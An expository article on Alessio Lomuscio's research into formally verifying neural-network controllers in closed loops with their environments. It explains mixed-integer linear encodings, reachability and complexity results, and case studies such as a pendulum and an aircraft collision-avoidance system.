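# Alessio Lomuscio's work on verifying neural agents in a closed loop with their environment

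## How a neural agent and its environment become one set of linear constraints

A neural network can control a machine. It takes in measurements of the machine's state and computes a command, the machine responds, and the network then takes in new measurements. Engineers train such a network, so nobody has written down the rule it follows, and test runs cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property in every situation the model allows, or to find a concrete case in which the property fails.

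In a *closed-loop system*, an agent acts on an environment, and each action changes the state that the agent observes next. A *neural agent* is an agent whose actions come from a trained neural network with fixed weights. Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, has worked since 2018 on proofs about neural agents in closed loops. According to his website, *Towards Verifiable AI*, he previously worked on model checking for multi-agent systems. In model checking, a program checks every possible behaviour of a model against a specification.

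Lomuscio began by verifying networks on their own. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) translates a network into linear constraints and uses a solver to determine whether any input from one set produces an output in another. One of the test networks balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Three of the four specifications held. The fourth required a clear preference for pushing right when the cart is near the left end of its track and the pole is close to upright. The solver took under a second to find a state that violates it, with the cart at the left end and still rolling left.

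That is a fault in a single output. Whether the pole then falls or the cart leaves the track depends on how the cart moves and on every later push. A network can also pass every check on its single outputs and still lead to an unsafe state. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) makes this point about a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose 45 networks had become a standard test case for verification. Most verification work on these networks checked statements such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". Such a statement doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the network will command a second later. When Bak and Tran analysed the whole loop, they found collisions, even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each command instantly, and another aircraft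 that flies only in a straight line.

### The model

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) added the environment to the verification problem. Their *agent-environment system* consists of an environment, an agent and a set I of initial states. The environment has a set S of states and a transition function t, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent is a function f from states to actions, computed by a neural network. The system therefore moves from state s to t(s, f(s)) at each step. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) define a step in the same way, but call the environment the "plant", as control engineers do.

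In the 2018 model, the agent has no memory and observes the complete state, and each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. According to the paper, full observation is assumed only for convenience, and adding a function between the state and the network's input would remove that assumption.

They ask whether some initial state leads to a given set of target states, which is a *reachability* question. To check safety, one takes the bad states as the target, and the desired answer is no. A property that concerns only a fixed number of steps is called a *bounded property*.

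The networks are ReLU networks, a common type in which each hidden unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is inactive and outputs zero when z is negative, and it is active and outputs z when z is positive. ReLU is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning that it is made of finitely many linear pieces, and so is any network that combines such units with weighted sums.

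Piecewise linear functions can be encoded as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and whole-number variables. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exist. Akintunde and colleagues therefore also need linear constraints for the initial states, the target states and the environment's transition function. When the transition function is not piecewise linear, as with a pendulum, they replace it with a ReLU network that approximates it.

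### One ReLU unit

Suppose that the input z of a unit always lies between a lower limit l, below zero, and an upper limit u, above zero. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, describe the output y with four inequalities and one variable δ, which is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The variable δ indicates which piece of the function applies. When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. When δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, and y must be zero.

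If l = −2, u = 3 and z = 1.5, the constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ 1.5, y ≤ 3δ and y ≤ 1.5 + 2(1 − δ). When δ = 0, y would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.5, which is impossible. When δ = 1, the constraints give y ≤ 3, y ≤ 1.5 and y ≥ 1.5, so y = 1.5, which is ReLU(1.5).

δ must be a whole number. If it could take any value between 0 and 1, δ = 0.7 would allow any output y from 1.5 to 2.1. Solvers use this looser problem because linear programs without whole-number variables are easy to solve. They solve it first, then fix some of the δ's. If the looser problem then has no solution, they discard every combination that contains those fixed values.

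The limits l and u need care for the same reason. The 2018 paper replaces both with a single large constant M and uses the opposite convention, in which δ = 0 for an active unit. A constant that is too small makes the method wrong. With u = 1 in the example, y ≤ 1 contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the constraints exclude a computation that the network really performs. A constant that is far too large leaves the method correct but inefficient. With l = −200 and u = 300, the loose problem would let y range from 1.5 to 120.9, which gives the solver almost no information.

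### Chaining the steps

These inequalities, taken for all the units, encode the whole network, with each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. Further constraints relate the current state and action to the next state. The two sets of constraints together describe one step of the loop.

Akintunde and colleagues encode n steps as n copies of the agent's constraints and n copies of the environment's, each copy with its own variables. The output state of copy k is the input state of copy k + 1. They add the constraints for the initial states at the start and those for the target at the end.

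This program has a solution exactly when the system can reach the target in n steps. Suppose first that some initial state leads to the target in n steps. Giving each variable the value that its quantity takes in that run satisfies all the constraints. Conversely, suppose the program has a solution. Its first state satisfies the constraints on I, so it is an initial state. The inequalities for each unit allow only the true ReLU output, so the action in the solution is the one the network would compute, and the environment's constraints allow only the true next state. The same argument applies at each step, and the last state lies in the target, so the solution describes a run of the system that reaches the target in n steps.

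A verification method is *sound* if the property holds in the model whenever the method concludes that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can settle every instance of its problem and reports only real violations. The n-step procedure is both. It can also check properties of actions, such as whether the agent can brake at a given moment, if one more copy of the network is added at the end and the constraint is placed on its output. Covering every number of steps would require raising n until no new states appear, which may never happen.

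### A cart over two steps

Among the paper's examples is a cart of one kilogram on a frictionless track that runs from 0 to 10. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. The agent applies a force a for one second, after which the position is p + v + a/2 and the velocity v + a. (If the cart would run past an end of the track, it stops there. This does not happen in the two steps below.)

The paper doesn't specify a network for the cart, so this example uses an invented one with a single unit, a = ReLU(1 − p), where p is the cart's position. The network pushes the cart forward while p is below 1, less strongly as p approaches 1. The cart starts at rest between 0 and 0.2, and the question is whether it can be at exactly 1.7 after two steps. Since p lies between 0 and 10, the unit's input 1 − p lies between −9 and 1, and these values serve as the limits.

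| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Initial states | 0 ≤ p₀ ≤ 0.2, v₀ = 0 |
| Agent, step 1 | a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ 1 − p₀, a₁ ≤ δ₁, a₁ ≤ 1 − p₀ + 9(1 − δ₁) |
| Environment, step 1 | p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + a₁/2, v₁ = v₀ + a₁ |
| Agent, step 2 | a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 1 − p₁, a₂ ≤ δ₂, a₂ ≤ 1 − p₁ + 9(1 − δ₂) |
| Environment, step 2 | p₂ = p₁ + v₁ + a₂/2, v₂ = v₁ + a₂ |
| Target | p₂ = 1.7 |

In the first step 1 − p₀ is at least 0.8, which rules out δ₁ = 0. So a₁ = 1 − p₀, and the cart moves to p₁ = 0.5 + 0.5p₀ with velocity v₁ = 1 − p₀. That position is at most 0.6, the unit is active again, and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.5p₀. Adding up,

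p₂ = (0.5 + 0.5p₀) + (1 − p₀) + (0.25 − 0.25p₀) = 1.75 − 0.75p₀.

For p₂ = 1.7 this gives p₀ = 1/15, about 0.067, which is an allowed starting position. The solver would return the run, with forces of about 0.93 and 0.47 and positions 0.067, 0.533 and 1.7. For p₂ = 1.8, p₀ would have to be −1/15, which is outside the allowed interval, so the program has no solution. This shows that none of the infinitely many starting positions in the interval leads to 1.8.

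The simplest form of *bound propagation*, a method that needs less computation, would not have settled the second case. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn, putting a₁ between 0.8 and 1, p₁ between 0.4 and 0.7, a₂ between 0.3 and 0.6, and p₂ between 1.35 and 2. The true range of p₂ is 1.6 to 1.75. The wider interval is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, and it includes 1.8. It is wider because the separate limits lose the connection between a low starting position and a strong push. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off across the current field: methods that propagate sets typically handle larger systems but lose precision, while combinatorial encodings keep the precision but need much more computation.

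The cart also shows that checking outputs one at a time can miss problems that develop over several steps. The invented agent never pushes backwards and doesn't push beyond position 1, so each output may look sensible for getting to 1, but the agent ignores velocity and cannot brake. From p₀ = 0, the cart passes 1 during the second step and ends that step at position 1.75 with a speed of 1.5. It then coasts and hits the end of the track in the eighth step.

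### How hard the problem is

Akintunde and colleagues show that reachability in one step, reachability in n steps and the question about actions are all NP-complete. A proposed solution to any of these problems is quick to check, but they are as hard as any problem with that property, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

Reachability is at least as hard to decide as 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses that each offer three alternatives. A ReLU network can evaluate such a formula, with an input for each variable and an output that reaches a certain value only if every clause is true. If the environment copies the agent's action into its state, a state with that value is reachable in one step exactly when the formula has a solution.

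The theorem holds, but two details of the original argument needed repair. To show that solutions are quick to check, the 2018 paper proposes guessing an initial state and running the system from it. An initial state is made of real numbers, which can have endless digits, so the proof must also show that a short one always suffices. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found this gap in an earlier proof about standalone networks, from which the 2018 paper also takes its 3-SAT construction. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which piece of each ReLU applies. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and has a solution of bounded length if it has one at all. The chained constraints have the same form, so the same fix works for n steps. The part of the 3-SAT construction meant to force each input to be near 0 or 1 was also faulty.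 Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Their proof also shows that the problem for a standalone network can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty comes from having to treat each unit as either active or inactive, which multiplies the cases, and every further step in a closed loop adds another set of units.

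### The pendulum study

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in NSVerify, a tool that writes out the constraints and passes them to the commercial solver Gurobi. They tested it on the pendulum task from OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control problems. The agent observes the pendulum's angle θ, which is zero when the pendulum is upright, and its angular velocity. It applies a torque between −2 and 2 every 0.05 seconds to bring the pendulum upright and hold it there.

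In the multi-step experiment, the pendulum starts between upright and π/64 (about 0.049 radians) to the right, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3, so it may be falling further. The experiment tests whether the angle can still be ε or more after n steps, for four small values of ε and for n from 1 to 8.

When the answer is yes, NSVerify returns a *counterexample trace*, a sequence of states and actions that shows how the property fails. For ε = π/100, about 0.031, and two steps, the trace starts at angle 0.049 and velocity 0.115. The agent applies a torque of −1.54, which brings the pendulum to angle 0.045 and velocity −0.075, then a torque of −0.93, which brings it to 0.037 and −0.176. The agent is pushing in the right direction, but after two steps the angle is still above ε. A trace like this helps an engineer distinguish a controller that is too slow from one that pushes the wrong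 way, which a bare "property violated" would not do.

When the answer is no, the tool reports that the constraints have no solution, so there is no trace to examine. This means that the angle is below ε after n steps from every starting angle and velocity in the range. In the experiments, the tool gave this answer once n was large enough, and a smaller ε required a larger n, as expected. However, the property only bounds the angle from above, so it also holds if the pendulum has swung past upright and is falling to the left. Proving that the agent holds the pendulum upright would need a second query for negative angles.

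Each step adds about 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables, so the program grows in proportion to n. The solving time grows much faster. These are the times in seconds on a desktop computer for a selection of the runs:

| Steps | ε = π/70 | ε = π/100 | ε = π/200 | ε = π/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
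| 6 | 20.29 | 16.91 | 17.06 | 18.44 |
| 8 | 77.42 | 83.29 | 149.81 | 99.77 |

The growth comes with chaining time steps together. Eight steps need nearly 2,000 binary variables and cover 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion. An unusually clumsy encoding does not seem to be the cause. Lomuscio and his colleagues knew of no other tool for closed loops, so they compared NSVerify with four programs for standalone networks, on 81 problems with a two-hour limit for each. NSVerify solved 63% of them, against 69% for the best of the others, and had the shortest average running time.

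## Environments with several possible next states

In the pendulum study, each torque in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Many environments are less predictable. A pilot told to climb may pull up gently or hard, and someone walking on ice may slide sideways. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues extended the agent-environment system to such cases, and in 2022 they published a journal version with full proofs, a faster implementation and a second case study.

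The main change to the model is that the transition function now returns a set of at most b possible next states instead of one. This makes the environment *non-deterministic*, meaning that it has several possible next states with no probabilities attached to them. The network still computes one action for each state, so all the uncertainty comes from the environment. Each possible next state must be a piecewise linear function of the current state and the action, so that the linear encoding can still be used.

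If each state has three possible next states (b = 3), a single initial state can lead to 3 states after one step, 9 after two and 59,049 after ten.

### Every path and some path

A *temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about how a system evolves, such as "always safe" or "eventually upright". Akintunde and colleagues use a restricted form of computation tree logic (CTL), which computer scientists designed for branching runs. Their *bounded CTL* starts from linear inequalities about the state, such as "the altitude difference is more than 100 feet", and combines them with "and", "or" and two temporal operators:

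- AXᵏ φ means that on every path, φ holds after k steps.
- EXᵏ φ means that on some path, φ holds after k steps.

Safety throughout the first k steps then means that AX¹ safe, AX² safe, and so on up to AXᵏ safe all hold. The operators can also be nested. For example, AX¹ EX¹ φ means that whatever happens in the first step, φ is still possible after the next one. The network fixes the agent's actions, so "possible" only means that the environment might happen to move in a way that makes φ true.

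### Why the time limit is there

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for statements of the form "on every path, a given condition eventually holds". They show that agent-environment systems, even without branching, can simulate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts, so none can decide for every such system whether it eventually reaches its halting state.

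Four numbers represent the machine and its endless tape. One number records the machine's internal state and another the symbol in the current cell, which is 0, 1 or 2. The cells to the left become the decimal digits of a number L, nearest cell first, and the cells to the right become the digits of a number R in the same way. To write a symbol s and move right, the environment sets L to (s + L)/10, takes the first digit of R as the new current symbol, and removes that digit from R. For example, if L = 0.21 and R = 0.12, and the machine writes a 2 and moves right, L becomes 0.221, the current symbol becomes 1, and R becomes 0.2.

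A ReLU network can extract a digit by rounding 10R down to a whole number, even though rounding has jumps and the network can only compute continuous functions. Since no digit is larger than 2, 10R always lies less than 0.3 above a whole number, and the network's output can rise from one digit to the next in the gaps between these ranges.

In this construction the agent does nothing. The proof also works if the whole machine is inside the agent's network and the environment only copies the action into the state. The proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits.

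### The cost of branching

With a limit of k steps, every question becomes decidable, and branching adds surprisingly little to the theoretical complexity of verifying safety. Bounded safety is coNP-complete. A single bad path refutes it, and that path can be checked quickly given its initial state and the environment's choices. Reachability in n steps was already NP-complete without branching, and safety is the complement of reachability, since a system is safe exactly when it cannot reach a bad state.

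Full bounded CTL appears to be harder. Akintunde and colleagues show that verifying it is PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They prove this by encoding logical formulas like "for every x there is a y such that …", whose variables are true or false, as verification problems. The environment sets one variable at each step, with AX representing "for every" and EX representing "there is". Once all the variables have values, the network evaluates the formula. Akintunde and colleagues also show that the problem is in coNExpTime, the class of problems in which a proposed violation can be checked in exponential time. This upper bound comes from the size of the MILP, which can grow exponentially with k.

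### One large program or many separate ones

The method checks that a property holds on every path by searching for a path on which it fails. Akintunde and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

The *monolithic* procedure builds one MILP. For each step, it contains a set of constraints for each of the b possible next states and a binary variable that switches each set on. Exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The solver therefore searches over the environment's choices and the active or inactive states of the ReLU units together. For a safety property, the program grows only in proportion to b and k. It grows exponentially when the property requires that some good path exists, because a violation then means that every path fails, and the program has to describe them all.

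The *compositional* procedure creates a separate MILP for each sequence of choices by the environment. When b = 3, there are 3ᵏ programs for k steps, or 729 for six steps. They are independent, so several processes can solve them in parallel, and the search stops as soon as one of them has a solution. Each program is simpler because the environment's choices are fixed, but it may not be much shorter. For six steps of the aircraft study below, the largest of the separate programs had 21,198 constraints in 2020, compared with 22,116 for the single large program.

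The 2020 tool, NANESVerify, and its successor VenMAS both implement the two procedures. For parallel solving, both used eight worker processes in the experiments.

### Two aircraft on a converging path

The main case study is VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). It is loosely based on an early prototype of a system for commercial aircraft. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500 feet per minute" (CL1500). It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The inputs are the other aircraft's altitude h relative to the pilot's aircraft, the climb rate v of the pilot's aircraft, and the time until the two aircraft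 lose horizontal separation. The pilot receives the advisory with the highest output score. The other aircraft flies level.

The pilot is part of the environment. After a CL1500 advisory, a pilot who is not yet climbing fast enough accelerates upwards by g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². These three values represent a continuous range. The encounter begins with the pilot's aircraft 129 to 133 feet above the other and descending towards it, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The property to check is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

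When the descent starts at 22.5 ft/s, the property fails at k = 3, and the counterexample is short enough to check by hand. The advisory is CL1500 at every step, and the pilot always picks the weakest acceleration, a = 8.05 ft/s². In each one-second step, h becomes h − v − a/2 and v becomes v + a. The right-hand columns apply the same advisory and acceleration to a descent that starts at 19.5 ft/s.

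| Step | h (ft), from −22.5 ft/s | v (ft/s) | h (ft), from −19.5 ft/s | v (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 | −129 | −19.5 |
| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 | −113.525 | −11.45 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 | −106.1 | −3.4 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 | −106.725 | 4.65 |

From the faster descent, the aircraft goes a little over two feet into the 100-foot band, just as it begins to climb. One step later it is outside again, at −103.4 feet. From the slower descent, it stays outside the band, which VenMAS proved for all ten steps and every combination of the three accelerations. At 28.5 ft/s, the aircraft spends four steps inside the band.

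The violation at 22.5 ft/s depends on the pilot being free to react weakly. If the pilot used the middle acceleration throughout, h would be −103.8 feet after three steps. An analysis of one typical pilot would therefore have missed the violation. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, an independent implementation of the study in a toolbox for computing reachable sets, uses only the middle values, and the 22.5 ft/s case is safe there.

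*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes a friendly competition between verification tools that used this study as a shared test. One entrant, NNV, reported that the system became unsafe within a few steps from all four of the original descent rates, including 19.5 ft/s, even with the middle acceleration. This contradicts the results from both VenMAS and JuliaReach. NNV can use over-approximations, so its result for 19.5 ft/s may be a false alarm.

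Even the confirmed violation is not a near collision, which requires less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same time. When h reaches −97.725, horizontal separation will not be lost for another 22 seconds, and the aircraft is already moving away. Julian and Kochenderfer judged safety at the moment horizontal separation is lost. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before that moment, with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, they proved that no near collision occurs, provided the pilot reacts at once and within the assumed limits. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, the guarantee no longer held. Their result does not automatically apply to an encounter that begins 25 seconds before horizontal separation is lost, with the aircraft already this close.

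### A problem with the units

Both versions of the study by Akintunde and colleagues give the advisories in feet per second, a misprint that Johnson and colleagues repeat. The correct unit is feet per minute, which Julian and Kochenderfer use, as do Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. CL1500 therefore means a climb of 25 ft/s, since 1500 ft/s would be faster than sound.

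The mistake doesn't change the pilot's response over three steps, because the climb rate only reaches 1.65 ft/s and the pilot keeps accelerating under either reading. It could matter from the sixth step, when the climb rate passes 25 ft/s and the pilot should stop accelerating.

The input to the networks is a more serious concern. In the original definition, the climb rate is also in feet per minute, but the arithmetic above works only in feet per second. Neither version of the study mentions a conversion. JuliaReach's code multiplies the climb rate by 60 when it tests whether the pilot has complied, but passes it to the networks unconverted. If the original study did the same, the networks computed their advisories for an aircraft in almost level flight, sinking at 22.5 feet per minute, when the modelled aircraft was sinking at 1,350. The trace would still be correct for the model as written,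 but correctly scaled inputs might produce different advisories.

### The frozen lake

The journal version adds a small game in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice. It starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The other two corners are holes. The ice is slippery, so a step may go in the chosen direction or to either side of it, but never backwards. Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

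VenMAS proved that the agent avoids the holes for up to ten steps, no matter how it slips. An agent next to a hole can avoid it by moving directly away, because none of the three possible moves then leads into the hole. The agent was not guaranteed to be at the goal after any particular number of steps from one to ten.

That second result is weak evidence about how well the agent was trained, because no agent could give such a guarantee, assuming that a move against the edge leaves the agent where it is, as in the standard version of the game. In the starting corner, every move could push the agent against the edge, so it could stay there forever. If the outcomes had probabilities, the chance of this would shrink toward zero over time. A non-deterministic environment has no probabilities, so the guarantee must hold on every possible path, including this one.

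### Which procedure is faster

The two versions of the study report opposite results for VerticalCAS, and the frozen lake results differ from both. The table shows the time in seconds to prove safety when the aircraft starts at −19.5 ft/s. "Many" refers to the separate programs solved in parallel.

| Steps | VerticalCAS 2020, single | VerticalCAS 2020, many | VerticalCAS 2022, single | VerticalCAS 2022, many | Frozen lake, single | Frozen lake, many |
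|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.40 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | over 2 hours | 39.6 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| 6 | over 2 hours | 797 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 241 | 1.16 |
| 8 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 14.7 | 3,476 | 10.3 |
| 10 | not reported | not reported | 0.48 | 172 | over 1 hour | 113 |

In 2020, the single program timed out after two hours in nine of 24 runs, all of them with four or more steps. Two years later it needed 0.18 seconds for six steps. The newer computer and solver cannot account for a speedup of at least 40,000 times, which came mainly from tighter limits on the variables. If the limits show that the previous advisory can only have been "clear of conflict", for example, the program needs just one of the nine networks for that step. Knowing the advisory also narrows the possible accelerations, which narrows the next state, and so on for each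 later step. Tight limits help the separate programs too, because VenMAS can discard a program without solving it when the limits already rule out a violation, but it still has to work through exponentially many programs.

On the frozen lake, the single program loses this advantage. The model represents the agent's position by nine variables, one for each tile, where the occupied tile is 1 and the rest are 0. An agent that walks down from the middle tile may end up below, to the left or to the right. A single program has to allow for all three, so each of those variables gets the limits 0 and 1. Because the limits apply to each variable separately, they also permit an agent on all three tiles at once, or on none. A program for one particular path avoids this problem because the agent's exact position is fixed at every step. In VerticalCAS, by contrast, the three accelerations lead to altitudes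 within about a foot of each other after one step, so limits that cover all three remain tight.

Although the single program was generally faster on VerticalCAS, it took up to half an hour for ten steps on steeper descents, near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, and once exceeded the one-hour limit. The separate programs were faster in a few of these cases.

### What a group of agents can bring about

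Everything so far concerns one agent with a fixed response to each state. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, also published in 2020, consider several agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose their actions by ordinary programmed rules, which may allow more than one action. Their specification language can express that a group of agents can bring about a condition after k steps, whatever the others do, which EX could not express. They tested the approach on two aircraft that each have their own VerticalCAS, with networks of seven hidden layers of 45 units and at most two accelerations for each pilot to choose from. They checked whether one pilot has a strategy that restores a safe distance when the aircraft start less than 100 feet apart vertically. From a relative altitude of about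 50 feet, the single program settled the question for five steps in under ten seconds, but from about 10 feet, neither procedure could settle it for four steps within an hour.

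## Agents with memory and properties without a time limit

The agents described so far choose each action from the current observation alone. That works when the observation contains everything relevant, but observations are often incomplete. For example, an agent that sees a pole's angle but not its angular velocity must remember the previous angle to tell whether the pole is falling or swinging back up.

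A *recurrent* neural network has a memory. It keeps a list of numbers h, its hidden state, and updates it at each step from the old hidden state and the latest observation o:

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V oₜ)

The matrices W and V contain fixed weights, h₀ is zero, and the network computes its action from hₜ. Each hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, so each action depends on every observation since the start. Two runs can therefore reach the same state of the environment and continue differently.

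### Unrolling the network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, replace the recurrent network with a feed-forward one, which has no memory. Over n steps, the recurrent network applies the formula above n times. Turning each application into a layer produces a feed-forward network that takes all n observations at once. They prove that this network gives the same output as the recurrent one for every sequence of n observations, so the linear constraints from 2018 apply to it.

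A feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at the first layer, but the fifth observation is not needed until the fifth layer, so the layers in between have to pass it along. There are two ways to do this. *Input on start* multiplies every observation by V in the first layer and passes the products along. *Input on demand* passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one by V at the layer that needs it. In the pendulum study below, the agent has 16 hidden units and observes two numbers, so input on start carries 16 numbers for every waiting observation, while input on demand carries two.

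Each time step also needs its own unrolled network, because the fifth action depends on five observations and the sixth on six. The networks for later steps have more layers and must store more observations for use in later layers, so the total number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps. Both methods need 273 variables for one step. For eight steps, input on start needs 11,130 variables and input on demand needs 4,970.

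Akintunde and colleagues implemented both methods, input on start and input on demand, in a tool called RNSVerify. They tested it on the pendulum, with the same starting states as in the 2018 multi-step experiment. This agent can only apply a torque of −1 or 1. They checked whether the pendulum is no more than ε to the left of upright after n steps. For eight steps and ε = π/10, the solver took 693 seconds with input on start and 0.7 seconds with input on demand. They write that input on demand is faster in all cases, but their table has five exceptions, all at two or three steps, with differences of at most 0.3 seconds.

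Program size explains only part of the difference. With input on demand and the same ε, seven steps took 32 seconds, far longer than eight steps did. A solver can stop at the first violation it finds, so it sometimes solves a larger program faster than a smaller one.

One counterexample trace, for three steps and ε = π/70 (about 0.045), starts with the pendulum upright and at rest. The agent pushes left three times, which brings the pendulum to an angle of −0.046 and a velocity of −0.472. The agent cannot apply zero torque, so its first push had to go one way or the other. But it keeps pushing left while the pendulum is already falling left, which is a clear fault in the training.

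### Keeping the memory in the program

Unrolling repeats work, since the network for the eighth action recomputes the hidden states of the first seven steps, which the program already contains. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoid this by giving the hidden state its own variables at each step and linking them to those of the previous step, just as the 2018 encoding chains the states of the environment. The program then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their method also handles networks with several recurrent layers, and environments with more than one possible next state.

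Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, first try a calculation that needs less compute than the solver. This calculation, *bound propagation through time*, applies bound propagation to the agent's memory as well as the environment's state. Sometimes the resulting limits prove the property. If they don't, they can still show that certain ReLU units are always active or always inactive, and those units no longer need a binary variable. Hosseini et al. call this use of the limits adaptive splitting.

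Their example is a network with three units. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1 at every step, and it computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

Here z is both the output and the memory, and it starts at 0. The task is to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three.

Bound propagation puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper limit for z then rises by 1 at each step, to 1, 2 and 3. This proves the property for two steps but not for three.

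The limit of 3 is much too high. For y₁ to be 1, x₂ must be 1 and x₁ must be 0, and then y₂ is also 1. More generally, y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ when x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. This difference is never positive, so z stays at 0 forever.

The exact program captures this, and the limits make it easier to solve. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is always active and can be written as x₁ + x₂. Each step then has two undecided units instead of three, so three steps have at most 64 combinations of active and inactive units instead of 512.

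### The lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on a standard test problem in which a small spacecraft must land between two flags in unpredictable wind. At each step, the agent fires one of three engines or does nothing. It observes the craft's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but not its velocity. The agent's network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to be verified is that the craft's tilt is below ε after a given number of steps. The table shows the range of times in seconds over three values of ε. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds.

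| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Memory as variables (2023) | With bound propagation (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding unrolling, which made the five-step problems about 100 times faster to solve. Hosseini and colleagues describe the further gain from bound propagation as around tenfold at larger numbers of steps, but it is a factor of about four at ten steps and only about 1.3 at six. The gain is much larger in the first few steps, where the bounds often prove the property without the solver. The solver was still needed in all runs from four steps on.

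All three methods come from overlapping groups of authors, so the comparison is not independent. The yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools does not provide an independent comparison either. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with four tools from other groups and 12 test problems, and gives feed-forward controllers as an example of the systems covered.

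### Proving "always" and refuting "eventually"

The 2025 method also covers *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if every run does. LTL includes the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which can be nested, as in "eventually always upright". No algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit, so the methods below sometimes have to return "unknown".

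Checking the first k steps is enough to refute "always safe" if it finds a violation, and to prove "eventually at the goal" if every run reaches the goal by then. However large k is, the check can't prove "always safe", because a violation could occur later. It also can't refute "eventually at the goal", because a run that hasn't reached the goal yet might still do so.

One way to prove that a property always holds, proposed by Akintunde and colleagues in 2018, is to increase the number of steps until no new states appear. The set of states collected by then, called a fixed point, contains every state the system can reach. However, even a very simple system may never reach a fixed point. For example, a number that starts at 1 and halves at every step produces 1, ½, ¼ and so on, adding a new state each time.

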